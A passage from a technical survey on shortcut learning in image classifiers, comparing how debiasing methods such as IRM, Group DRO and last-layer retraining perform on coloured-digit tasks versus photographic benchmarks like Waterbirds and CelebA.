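Only the first row shows that a network learned the lower half when the digit predicted the label perfectly. The high score for coats and dresses does not show this, because a network that had never seen clothing did as well. For cars and trucks, predictions from the features were barely better than guessing.

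With a cue strength of 0.99 or 0.95, however, the retrained last layer beat the baseline for all three kinds of lower half and nearly matched a network trained on the lower halves alone. If each of the 10,000 car and truck photographs appears once and a fifth are set aside, a cue strength of 0.99 leaves about 80 counterexamples. That was enough for the network to learn features of cars and trucks, even though its original last layer still gave too much weight to the digit.

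This narrows the claim of Shah and colleagues without contradicting it. They tested only digits that perfectly predicted the label, and measured only the network's output. In that setting, with photographs of cars and trucks, the features also seem to lack information about the photograph, at least any that a linear classifier can recover. If a few examples break the link between digit and label, or the lower half is not much harder to learn than the digit, the network learns both halves but its output depends mostly on one.

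Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern with coloured digits, in a task with five colours and five classes of two digits each. They retrained the last layer on images with random colours. The table gives worst-group accuracies. An ordinary network trained without any link between colour and label scored 94.5%.

| Cue strength | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.1% | 66.0% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
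| Last layer retrained | 93.8% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

The two rightmost columns are hard to interpret without a baseline like the one for the dominoes. A linear classifier on raw pixels identifies the ten MNIST digits with 88% accuracy, so a network's features could give 77.3% accuracy here even if the network had learned little about shape.

Retraining the last layer makes a classifier use the correct half only if the labelled images include ones in which the two halves indicate different classes, because those labels determine which half the classifier learns to use. The method works for a similar reason on photographs such as the bird pictures of Sagawa and colleagues.

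### Ten classes and two separate networks

Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, extended the dominoes to ten classes by pairing each digit with one CIFAR-10 class. They also used a different architecture, in which one ResNet-18 processes the digit and another processes the photograph. Each produces 512 features, and a single linear layer predicts the class from all 1,024.

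This design let them remove one half's contribution without altering the image. To measure how well the network classifies from the photograph alone, they replaced the digit's 512 features with their average over all digits. The table shows the accuracies, where guessing gives 10%.

| What Addepalli and colleagues trained | Training images | Accuracy from the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary training | dominoes | 51.9% |
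| Then a new last layer | dominoes | 52.7% |
| Then a new last layer | dominoes with shuffled digits | 65.1% |
| Whole network from the start | dominoes with shuffled digits | 88.5% |

The network scored 51.9% from the photograph when the digit's features were averaged. This is far above guessing, so the photograph does influence its answers. The photograph might still not outweigh a conflicting digit, because averaging makes the digit's features neutral, and even a weak signal from the photograph can then decide the answer. The same network scored 97.4% from the digit when the photograph's features were averaged.

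The last two rows separate two causes of the poor reading. The network falls 36.6 points short of the 88.5% that the architecture can reach. A new last layer trained on shuffled digits recovers 13.2 of these points, so the original last layer underused the features. The other 23.4 points, most of the shortfall in this task, are lost in the features before the last layer, so retraining that layer could not recover them.

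Addepalli and colleagues explain the last layer's role with their feature replication hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a simple feature many times and a complex one only a few times. They tested this on a two-class coloured task with the digits 1 and 5. Of the 32 features before the last layer, 26 tracked the colour and 4 tracked the shape, with a correlation above 90% in each case. Colour predicted the label less well than shape did in that task.

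Copying a feature increases its influence on a linear classifier that maximises the margin, the gap between the classes. Suppose that a simple and a complex feature are equally informative. With one copy of each, both get a weight of 1. With d copies of the simple feature, each of the d + 1 inputs gets a weight of 2/(d + 1), so the simple feature has a total weight of 2d/(d + 1) and the complex one has 2/(d + 1). With 9 copies of the simple feature, the totals are 1.8 and 0.2, although neither feature has become more informative.

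Their remedy, the feature reconstruction regulariser, adds a penalty while the last layer is retrained on ordinary dominoes:

‖ f(x) − T(Wᵀ f(x)) ‖

Here f(x) is the list of features, W the weights of the last layer and T a second mapping meant to rebuild the features from the network's ten outputs. If the outputs depended only on the digit, T could not rebuild the photograph's features from them, and the penalty would be high. Having d copies of one feature brings no advantage, because T can rebuild them all from a single number. For the example with equally informative features, Addepalli and colleagues prove that the penalty gives both the same total weight again.

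On the ten-class dominoes, the penalty raised accuracy on the photograph half from 51.9% to 59.1%. Keeping the new last layer fixed and training the two feature networks further with the same penalty raised it to 68.1%. Neither step used mixed dominoes, and accuracy on ordinary ones stayed at 99.8%. The features also improved, since another last layer trained on shuffled digits then reached 77.4% instead of 65.1%. The method pushes the network to use both halves without identifying which one is correct.

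### Forgetting the photograph during training

The theorem of Shah and colleagues does not cover what happens to the complex feature later in training. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) study this question in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, for networks with one hidden layer and two classes, trained from very small initial weights with infinitely small steps.

Early on, all the outputs are close to zero, so every training example pulls on the weights equally hard and the hidden units do not affect each other. What a unit does depends on the direction v of its input weights and on the function

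G(v) = (1/2n) · Σᵢ yᵢ · max(0, v·xᵢ)

which measures how much more strongly a unit pointing in that direction responds to one class than to the other. (The proofs use a slightly smoothed version.) Units turn towards directions where G is extreme and grow exponentially, at a rate set by the size of G. Those that reach the most extreme directions soon dwarf the rest. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that these directions depend only on the data, so adding hidden units doesn't add features. Their notion of simplicity is therefore different from that of Shah and colleagues. A network is simple if a few directions determine its behaviour, however many units it has.

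The analysis covers training to the end for only one kind of data, with four clusters arranged like the points of a compass. North and south belong to one class and east and west to the other, so no single straight line separates the classes. By the end of training, the network retains only the four cluster directions. The proof assumes that a network with four units behaves this way, and simulations support the assumption. In another simulation, with 4,096 units, almost all the units lined up with the four directions.

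If the same holds for larger networks, longer training on dominoes should make the photograph harder to recover. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this on the ten-class version with a single ResNet-18 that takes the whole domino as input. They trained it for 256 epochs, starting from weights 32 times smaller than usual. At intervals they trained a linear classifier to predict the photograph's class from the network's features for mixed dominoes.

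This classifier's accuracy never exceeded about 45%, while the same training recipe reaches around 90% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. With a mild penalty on large weights, its accuracy fell by about 8 points between epochs 64 and 256, as the theory suggests. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights to maintain it. The features still contained some information about the photograph, but the signal had become so faint that the classifier had to amplify it.

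The 45% is also well below the 65.1% that Addepalli and colleagues got by retraining the last layer. Their separate network for the photograph can represent only the photograph, whereas in a single network both halves compete for the same features. This probably explains much of the difference, although the initial weights and the images used for the new classifier also differ.

### Training a second model to find the other half

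If one network learns only the digit, several networks together might also learn the photograph. Shah and colleagues tested this idea on their artificial data by training networks from different random starting points and combining their predictions. When all the features were equally simple, different networks relied on different ones, and accuracy rose from 75% to about 90% with five networks and about 95% with ten. When one feature was simpler but noisy, every network relied on it and made the same mistakes, so accuracy stayed at 75% however many networks they combined.

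Other methods therefore train the models to differ, and dominoes are a convenient test because the second solution is known. D-BAT, from Pagliardini and co-authors' *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains a second model to fit the training labels but disagree with the first on unlabelled images from another source. Suppose that the unlabelled images are all mixed dominoes and the first model follows the digit. Of the four rules that fit the training data, only the photograph rule disagrees with the digit rule on both kinds of mixed image, so the second model has to learn the photograph rule.

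If the unlabelled images also include ordinary dominoes, requiring the classifiers to disagree conflicts with the training labels. DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), instead trains classifiers to make statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled images. The digit rule and the photograph rule meet that condition when all four combinations of digit and photograph are equally common. A few labels then determine which classifier to keep.

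Teney and co-authors, in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), do not need unlabelled images. They train many models at once and penalise them for responding to the same parts of the input, which they measure with input gradients, as Ross and colleagues did for marked pixels. They test the method on collages of four blocks, each from a different dataset and each predictive of the label. A second model that avoids the digit could rely on any of the other three blocks, so finding a model that uses a particular block requires training many models.

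All these methods still require someone to choose among the models, and the training set cannot help because every model fits it. For the two-class dominoes, one labelled image of a 0 above a truck would be enough to choose if both models read their half perfectly. A model that reads the photographs with 95.4% accuracy will occasionally get such an image wrong, so a few labelled images are safer.

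## How methods that work on digits perform on photographs

Researchers have tested many of the methods above on both digits and photographs. The simplest comparison uses a method's gain, which is its accuracy minus that of ordinary training on the same test. Most gains are smaller on photographs, and some are negative. Methods that are given the cue for at least some images keep much of their gain.

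### One comparison, three kinds of shortcut

Bahng and colleagues compared ReBias with LearnedMixin and RUBi on three shortcuts: background colour in Biased MNIST, texture in a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, and scenery in videos of ten human actions, where a network may recognise swimming by the pool. They trained the video networks on clips from Kinetics and tested them on Mimetics, in which a mime artist performs the same actions without any context.

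For texture, the cue-only network g was BagNet18, in which each feature depends on a patch at most 43 pixels wide, compared with 435 for the main network. For the videos, g was a network that processes one frame at a time, so it cannot detect motion. The scores in the ImageNet column weight each common combination of texture and class equally.

| Training | Biased MNIST, average of four cue strengths | ImageNet subset | Mimetics |
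|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.2% | 88.8% | 18.9% |
| Network g alone | 10.0% | 65.9% | 18.4% |
| LearnedMixin | 57.2% | 62.7% | 11.4% |
| RUBi | 60.2% | 88.6% | 13.4% |
| ReBias | 62.7% | 90.5% | 22.4% |

LearnedMixin beat ordinary training by 6 points on digits but scored 26 points below it on ImageNet, and lower than BagNet18. On the usual ImageNet test, ordinary training gets 90.8%, while Bahng and colleagues give LearnedMixin's score as 64.1% in their table and 67.9% in their text. RUBi beat ordinary training by 9 points on digits but scored 0.2 points below it on ImageNet. Its gain on digits is doubtful, since RUBi did not beat ordinary training when Chakraborty and Das reran the digit experiments.

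On the Mimetics videos, LearnedMixin and RUBi both scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. They also did badly on Kinetics, with 12.3% for LearnedMixin and 22.4% for RUBi against 54.5% for ordinary training, so they had barely learned the task. Bahng and colleagues suspect that the two methods failed to converge because the task is too hard for methods that modify the network's outputs during training. If so, the Mimetics scores are weak evidence about whether these methods reduce reliance on scenery.

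ReBias gained 11.5 points on digits, but only 1.7 on ImageNet and 3.5 on Mimetics. About two thirds of the ImageNet gain also appears on the usual test, so most of it may be a general improvement unrelated to texture. Two other test sets provide slightly stronger evidence for ReBias. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 29.6% on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that ImageNet networks tend to get wrong, often because of the background. It rose from 54.2% to 57.5% on ImageNet-C, whose images contain noise, blur and similar damage.

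The texture cue lowered the score of ordinary training by only 2 points on ImageNet, compared with up to 90 for the colour cue on digits. Even BagNet18, which was built to rely on texture and can only detect features within a small patch, dropped by 1.8 points on the same comparison. ReBias therefore had little to correct, so its small gains on ImageNet do not settle whether it can remove reliance on texture.

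### Invariance penalties outside Coloured MNIST

Besides Coloured MNIST, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran IRM on five collections of richer images, each divided into several sources, and tested on one source at a time:

- VLCS combines four photo collections.
- PACS and Office-Home mix photographs with drawings and other styles.
- Terra Incognita contains wildlife pictures from automatic cameras in different places.
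- DomainNet covers six styles, from photographs to quick sketches.

The table gives IRM's accuracy minus that of ordinary training, in percentage points, under the three selection rules.

| Image set | Training data | Leave one environment out | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | −0.2 | +2.1 | +11.7 |
| VLCS | +0.7 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| PACS | −1.3 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| Office-Home | −0.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
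| Terra Incognita | +0.7 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| DomainNet | −5.5 | −5.5 | −5.6 |

On average over the five richer sets, IRM trails ordinary training under every selection rule, by 1.3, 1.7 and 2.1 points. Selecting with test data, which greatly improved IRM's results on digits, does not help it here. Under that rule, IRM's average over all seven datasets in the study (the five richer sets, Coloured MNIST and a set of rotated digits) is still slightly higher than ordinary training's, 69.2% against 68.9%, but only because of Coloured MNIST.

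The other methods in the study follow a similar pattern. The next table shows their gains under test-data selection, with the five richer sets averaged.

| Method | Gain on Coloured MNIST | Average gain on the five richer sets |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | +11.7 | −2.1 |
| MMD | +4.9 | −0.3 |
| C-DANN | +3.5 | −1.0 |
| Group DRO | +2.7 | −1.4 |
| Mixup | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| MLDG | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| DANN | −0.2 | −1.1 |
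| CORAL | −0.9 | +0.3 |

Every method that beat ordinary training on Coloured MNIST did worse than ordinary training on the richer sets. Three methods beat it there, but by too little to mean much, and they gained nothing on the digits. DomainNet alone accounts for just over half of IRM's deficit on the richer sets and all of MMD's and Group DRO's. The more cautious reading is that success on Coloured MNIST did not predict success on the richer sets at all.

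One possible reason is that these sets pose different problems. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that a new source in the richer sets changes how the images look but probably carries no information about the labels, whereas in Coloured MNIST it changes the relation between image and label. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) measured this difference in *OoD-Bench*. They call a shift diversity shift when features appear only in the training data or only in the test data, and correlation shift when features appear in both but relate differently to the label. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction, and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable that influences both the label and some of the features.

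For features z that occur in both datasets, with density p in training and q in the test, correlation shift is

½ · ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Coloured MNIST makes this easy to check by hand. Suppose the colour error is 0.1 in a single training environment and 0.9 in the test, and each colour covers half the images in both. Among red images, label 1 has a probability of 0.9 in training and 0.1 in the test, and label 0 has the reverse, so the inner sum is 1.6. The same holds for green, and the total is 0.8. For real images z is unknown, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images and estimate the densities from its features. Their estimate for this case is 0.67, which is somewhat too low, and it falls to zero as the two colour errors become equal.

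By this measure, PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita show mostly diversity shift. Besides Coloured MNIST, the benchmark has two datasets where correlation shift dominates, a modified CelebA (celebrity faces) and NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles). These two are a fairer test of whether IRM's advantage holds on photographs. The table shows six of the sixteen algorithms that Ye and colleagues compared.

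| Algorithm | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| IRM | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| V-REx | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| MMD | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| RSC | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |

IRM leads by 30 points on digits, but it trails by 1.8 points on CelebA and leads by only 1.2 on NICO, where the standard errors are about 2 points. MMD leads by 21 points on digits and trails on both photograph datasets.

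Ye and colleagues score each algorithm by adding a point for every dataset on which it beats ordinary training by more than the standard error, and subtracting one for every dataset on which it falls short by as much. V-REx and Group DRO lead on correlation shift with +1 each. RSC, which during training suppresses the features a network relies on most, and MMD lead on diversity shift with +2 each. But V-REx and Group DRO each earned their single point on Coloured MNIST, and without that dataset no algorithm has a positive score on correlation shift. Ye and colleagues likewise conclude that the algorithms remain vulnerable to misleading cues in realistic images.

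### Gains that survive on Waterbirds and CelebA

Results are better for methods that receive group labels, which state the class and the cue for each image. Some methods need these labels for the whole training set, others only for a validation set. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares ten such methods on the noisy two-colour digits from Jo's earlier paper, the Waterbirds photographs of Sagawa and colleagues, and blond hair in CelebA. The first row of the table gives the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training, and the other rows give each method's gain over it in percentage points.

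| Method | Group labels | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (accuracy) | none | 3.4% | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| LISA | training and validation | +69.9 | +26.6 | +41.6 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | +69.7 | +28.0 | +41.6 |
| PDE | training and validation | +69.2 | +27.7 | +43.3 |
| POTER | validation | +69.1 | +28.3 | +42.7 |
| GIC | validation | +68.8 | +23.7 | +41.7 |
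| SSA | validation | +67.7 | +26.4 | +42.1 |
| JTT | validation | +63.9 | +21.2 | +33.8 |
| DFR | training and validation | +56.4 | +27.6 | +33.0 |
| LEIA | validation | +52.6 | +28.1 | +37.3 |
| AFR | validation | +50.1 | +27.8 | +34.3 |

All ten methods improve on ordinary training on all three datasets, which the invariance penalties did not do. The gains are smaller on photographs, mostly because ordinary training already has much higher worst-group accuracy there. On the digits, ordinary training misclassifies almost every image in its worst group.

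The ranking of methods on digits carries over only partly to photographs. Rank correlation is 1 when two datasets put the methods in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For these ten methods, it is about 0 between the digits and Waterbirds, about 0.6 between the digits and CelebA, and about 0.2 between Waterbirds and CelebA, so the digits predict the order on CelebA better than Waterbirds does. These figures are rough because there are only ten methods, and the order on Waterbirds is largely noise because eight of the ten scores lie within two points of each other. Still, the order also differs between the two photographic datasets, so a method's rank on either one is not a safe guide to photographs in general.

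DFR, AFR and LEIA are the three weakest methods on digits but do as well as the others on Waterbirds. DFR and AFR retrain only the last layer of an ordinary network.

POTER, proposed by Jo and colleagues, weights each training image by its similarity to a small set of labelled validation images, which come mostly from the groups where the cue misleads. It measures similarity by distance in a pretrained network's features and compares an image only with validation images of its own class. Calculated from the average group weights that Jo and colleagues report, the cue strength falls from 0.80 to about 0.58 on the digits and from 0.95 to about 0.64 on Waterbirds. After weighting, colour is a weaker predictor than shape on the digits, so ordinary training should lead a model to rely on shape.

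Wrong labels, however, hurt Group DRO much more on Waterbirds than on Coloured MNIST, where it comes close to the 75% ceiling despite the flipped labels. When Jo and colleagues flipped a share of the Waterbirds training labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9% with 10% flipped and to 54.3% with 20% flipped. With 20% flipped, AFR fell from 88.3% to 61.2%, but POTER fell only from 90.9% to 87.9%. Flipping a Waterbirds label leaves the background as it was, so with a fifth of the labels flipped, about 700 landbirds on land are labelled "waterbird" and outnumber the 45 or so correctly labelled waterbirds on land. In Coloured MNIST the colour follows the flipped label, which spreads the wrong labels evenly over the groups. Good results on the noisy digits are therefore not evidence that a method tolerates label noise in photographs.

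### A photographic set with a weak cue

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a third photographic set, MetaShift, in which the task is to tell cats from dogs and the cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Ordinary training already gets 82.6% in the worst group on MetaShift. The table again gives gains in worst-group accuracy.

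| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (accuracy) | 30.9% | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% |
| SCER | +42.7 | +22.1 | +28.8 | +4.1 |
| LISA | +42.3 | +19.6 | +23.7 | +1.5 |
| Group DRO | +42.2 | +9.5 | +26.4 | +3.0 |
| PDE | +42.0 | +21.2 | +28.4 | −4.5 |
| ReSample | +41.3 | +8.6 | +24.8 | +3.0 |
| ElRep | +15.6 | +19.7 | +28.8 | −10.5 |

SCER, the method of Park and colleagues, computes the average features of each group. It penalises the classifier for relying on directions that separate groups of the same class, and rewards it for using directions that separate the classes within one background. SCER has the largest gain in every column, tied with ElRep on CelebA, which is unsurprising because the results come from the paper that introduced it. ElRep, which penalises the size of the last layer's features, is by far the weakest on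 digits and on MetaShift.

The losses on MetaShift are less certain than they look, because a method may do better when its inventors tune it. Park and colleagues apparently ran PDE and ElRep themselves on MetaShift and the digits, but copied the two methods' Waterbirds and CelebA scores from the papers on those methods. They took most of the other scores from a separate benchmark.

The baselines also differ between papers, which changes the gains. At the same stated cue strength of 0.8, ordinary training scores 3.4% in the worst group of the coloured digits in Jo and colleagues' table and 30.9% in Park and colleagues'. On CelebA it scores 47.7% in the first and 62.6% in the second. PDE scores 91.0% on CelebA in both papers, so its gain is 43 points in the first and 28 in the second.

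### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining did better on photographs than on the hardest digit task. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of ordinary ResNet-50 networks on a small set of photographs with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both.

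They had found with the dominoes that a network trained at a cue strength of 1.0 learned almost nothing usable about cars and trucks, but the same test on birds gave a different result. They built versions of Waterbirds with different cue strengths and tested each network on both the usual pictures and the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, usual pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
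|---|---|---|
| Cue strength 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Cue strength 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Cue strength 1.0 | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even without a single counterexample in training, the network could recognise the birds once the background was gone, scoring only 1.5 points lower on the grey pictures than a network trained on grey pictures alone. But the domino networks started from random weights, while the bird networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the difference is not only between digits and photographs.

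For ordinary networks, the gain from retraining the last layer depends on the version of the digits. This method, which Kirichenko and colleagues call DFR, recovered most of the lost accuracy on their coloured digits, which have no flipped labels. On the noisy digits of Jo and colleagues, it reaches only 59.8%, but that score comes from a variant that retrains on training images, which Kirichenko and colleagues found clearly worse than using held-out images. On CelebA, the same variant gets 80.7% and the held-out version gets 88.3%.

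The method also works on ImageNet, which has no deliberately added cue, but its effect is smaller. Kirichenko and colleagues tested it on pictures in which an object's texture conflicts with its shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 based 21.4% of its decisions on shape. Retraining the last layer on ImageNet images whose texture had been replaced raised this to 34.0%, but ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Retraining on a mixture of original and altered images gave 30.6% and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Training the whole network on the altered images from the start had a much larger effect, with 81.4% of decisions based on shape.

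### How strong and how common cues are in real data

The digit tasks give every image a cue that points strongly to one label. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, examined whether real datasets do the same, using two measures. The magnitude of a cue value, such as a red digit or a water background, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the label distribution among images with that value from the overall label distribution. The prevalence of a cue is the share of images with a cue value whose magnitude is above a threshold.

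With a threshold of 0.1 and two equally common labels, a cue value counts if it predicts its label at least 71% of the time. Both colours in Coloured MNIST easily meet this condition, so its prevalence is 1, as it is for the other benchmarks that Kuang and colleagues examined. They found a prevalence of 0.08 for the link between men and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of web photographs, and 0.15 for race as a cue in COMPAS, a table of risk scores for criminal defendants.

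These are only two examples, and one of them contains no images. Applying the definition to the photographic sets above, with the group sizes Kirichenko and colleagues report, gives Waterbirds a prevalence of 1, since both backgrounds are strong cues. CelebA has a prevalence of about 0.4 because only "male" passes the threshold. Blond hair is rare among men, but it is also fairly uncommon among women, so "female" is not a strong cue. Kuang and colleagues prove that with two cue values and two labels, both values can be strongly biased only if the cue and the label are split in similar proportions. Designers of digit tasks arrange this, but CelebA does not meet the condition, since 42% of its faces are male and only 15% are blond.

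Kuang and colleagues then varied magnitude and prevalence in coloured digits and tested four methods that work without cue labels. In Learning from Failure, a first network finds the cue. DisEnt separates cue features from core features and recombines them across images. The other two, marked BE, are versions of these with a more strongly biased first network. The table gives gains over ordinary training, in points. For the digits, the gains are measured on images whose cue conflicts with the label. BAR contains photographs of actions in typical places, such as climbing on rock walls.

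| Method | Digits, strong and common cue | Digits, strong but rare cue | Digits, weak and rare cue | BAR | NICO | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | +17.1 | −27.2 | −22.7 | +2.4 | +9.1 | −6.5 |
| DisEnt | +19.8 | −18.7 | −17.2 | +23.8 | −2.9 | +0.2 |
| BE, Learning from Failure | +18.4 | −5.2 | −7.5 | +3.1 | +1.5 | −3.6 |
| BE, DisEnt | +19.0 | −7.6 | −10.0 | +27.4 | −3.0 | −2.7 |

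In the usual setup, where the cue is strong and common, the four methods look about equally good. When the cue is rare, all four do worse than ordinary training, even on the images they are supposed to help with. They also lower accuracy when there is no cue. On unbiased coloured digits, ordinary training scores 94.1% and Learning from Failure scores 70.2%.

The four methods no longer give consistent results on photographs. DisEnt gains 24 points on BAR but loses 3 on NICO. On Waterbirds, Learning from Failure's result is the opposite of what its digit score suggests. Its accuracy is 50.02% with no variation between runs, probably because the network gave every image the same answer. Low prevalence can't explain the results on Waterbirds, where every image carries a strong cue.

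Kuang and colleagues traced the failure on rare cues to the first network. When most images contain no misleading cue, this network learns the digits themselves, and the method then gives too little weight to the images most useful for learning the digits. To fix this, they cut the images into patches and shuffle them while training the first network, so that it can learn colours but not shapes. This brought Learning from Failure back to 91.0% on the weak and rare cue, level with ordinary training, and to 90.6% on the strong but rare cue, five points above ordinary training.

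This repair also worked on photographs, improving all four methods on all three sets by 0.7 to 16.6 points. With the repair, DisEnt beat ordinary training by 14 points on NICO and 12 on Waterbirds. The other three methods still did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds.

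## Why digit tasks and photographs give different results

Digit tasks differ from photographic ones in several ways, and each difference could explain why gains on digits shrink or vanish on photographs. Researchers have run experiments on two of these differences, how easily a network can extract the cue and how well the cue predicts the label. The argument that Coloured MNIST's environments are unusually simple is theoretical. Another difference is that most photographic work relies on pretraining, and the main evidence for its effect is one comparison that also changed other things.

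| Task | Training labels the core feature predicts | Training labels the cue predicts | Most accurate rule for the pooled training data | Usual starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST (2019) | 75% | 85% | follow the colour | random |
| Biased MNIST, one colour | 100% | 99% to 99.9% | read the digit | random |
| Two-class dominoes | 100% | 100% | either half | random |
| Waterbirds | 100% | 95% | recognise the bird | pretrained on ImageNet |
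| PACS and similar collections | 100% | no deliberate cue | recognise the object | pretrained on ImageNet |

Coloured MNIST is the only task here in which the best rule for the pooled training data relies on the cue, so a network that uses colour has fitted its data well. On Waterbirds, a network could get every training label right by recognising the bird, so relying on the background is a failure of training. A method that fixes one of these problems won't necessarily fix the other. This may be a large part of why IRM's lead on Coloured MNIST did not carry over to photographs, but that is an inference from how the datasets are built, and no experiment has isolated the effect.

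### How easily a network can extract the cue

Colour is easier to read from a picture than shape. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is the share of training labels it predicts correctly, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it.

Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately in artificial data. Each example starts from two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of each number matches the class with a chosen probability, which sets how predictive the feature is. They multiplied each number by its own factor, placed it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional input space and added the two results. A larger factor makes a feature more available but leaves its predictivity unchanged. Even the best possible classifier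 would make some use of the shortcut, so they counted only reliance beyond that level as shortcut bias.

The core feature matched the label 90% of the time. Networks relied more on a shortcut that was equally predictive but more available, and if its availability was increased enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with network depth and was small in linear models.

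A theorem about very wide networks with one hidden layer gives a formula for this trade-off. Let a be a feature's factor and μ a number that grows with its predictivity. A network with ReLU units is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, while a linear network favours neither. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so the ReLU network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's factor is about a quarter larger than the other's. The proof relies on approximations, and the difference between the features appears only in a ninth-order derivative, so the formula can suggest which feature the network is more sensitive to, but not by how much.

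Hermann and colleagues found the same preference in images. They placed a circle and a square in each one, made the colour of each object predictive of the class, and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was more predictive. The background fills most of a typical photograph and most of a Biased MNIST image, which may be why networks use it so readily.

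They then trained networks on Waterbirds, using sets of 1,200 images in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As they made the background a stronger cue, accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Faces from CelebA gave a similar result, with "attractive" as the label and a smile as the cue. In further Waterbirds runs, networks relied more on the bird when it filled more of the picture, or when the researchers removed parts of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or added noise to it.

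So availability matters on photographs too. It could explain the gap only if the cue's advantage over the core feature were larger on digits, which is difficult to measure. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity, and lists several rival definitions. One counts low-frequency features as simple, and another counts features as simple if a linear classifier can read them from an untrained network. The explanation also risks being circular. On the unaltered Waterbirds images, Hermann and colleagues infer from networks' over-reliance on the background that it is more available, so its availability cannot also explain the over-reliance. The altered backgrounds are better evidence because the researchers stated in advance which changes should make the background less available.

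In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measure of availability rose with the correlation between shortcut and label, so availability and predictivity are not fully separate in practice. The paper also found a second shortcut in Waterbirds that networks learned more slowly than the bird early in training. The measure ranked this shortcut below the bird and therefore failed to detect it.

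Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so each cue predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the cues disagreed. A fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) all classified by colour nearly every time, although the ResNet-20 also used the other cues slightly.

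ResNet-20s of different widths were trained to label the pictures by one cue alone. The table gives the number of parameters needed for a training error below 1%, as a measure of how simple each cue is.

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

The ResNet-20 also preferred the cues in this order. Scimeca and colleagues explain this with an earlier theoretical result that randomly chosen weights are exponentially less likely to produce a complex function than a simple one. If simple solutions fill more of the space of possible weights, training should end in them more often. The step from random weights to trained ones is the weak point of the argument, and they tested it indirectly. They randomly disturbed the weights of a network that relied on shape, size or orientation, then retrained it on the ambiguous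 pictures. The larger the disturbance, the more the network shifted to colour. Networks that had started with colour kept using it.

The researchers repeated these experiments on photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the cues. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated, and disturbed networks did not return to relying mainly on one cue. The three cues did not fully explain the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images, so the networks probably also used other, unlabelled cues.

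This comparison is the closest to a direct test of whether easy cues explain the gap. The architectures, image size and perfect cues stayed the same, and the preference was milder on photographs. The result does not show that simplicity is the reason, because Scimeca and colleagues did not measure how many parameters the face cues need.

### How well the cue predicts the label

Flipped labels explain why ordinary training follows colour on Coloured MNIST, but not why it fails on Biased MNIST or Waterbirds, where the core feature is perfect. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied this case. To exclude less fundamental causes of failure, they considered only tasks that meet five conditions:

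- The core feature determines the label in every environment.
- The distribution of the core feature is the same in every environment.
- Among examples with the same label, the cue is independent of the core feature.
- The cue takes only two values in training.
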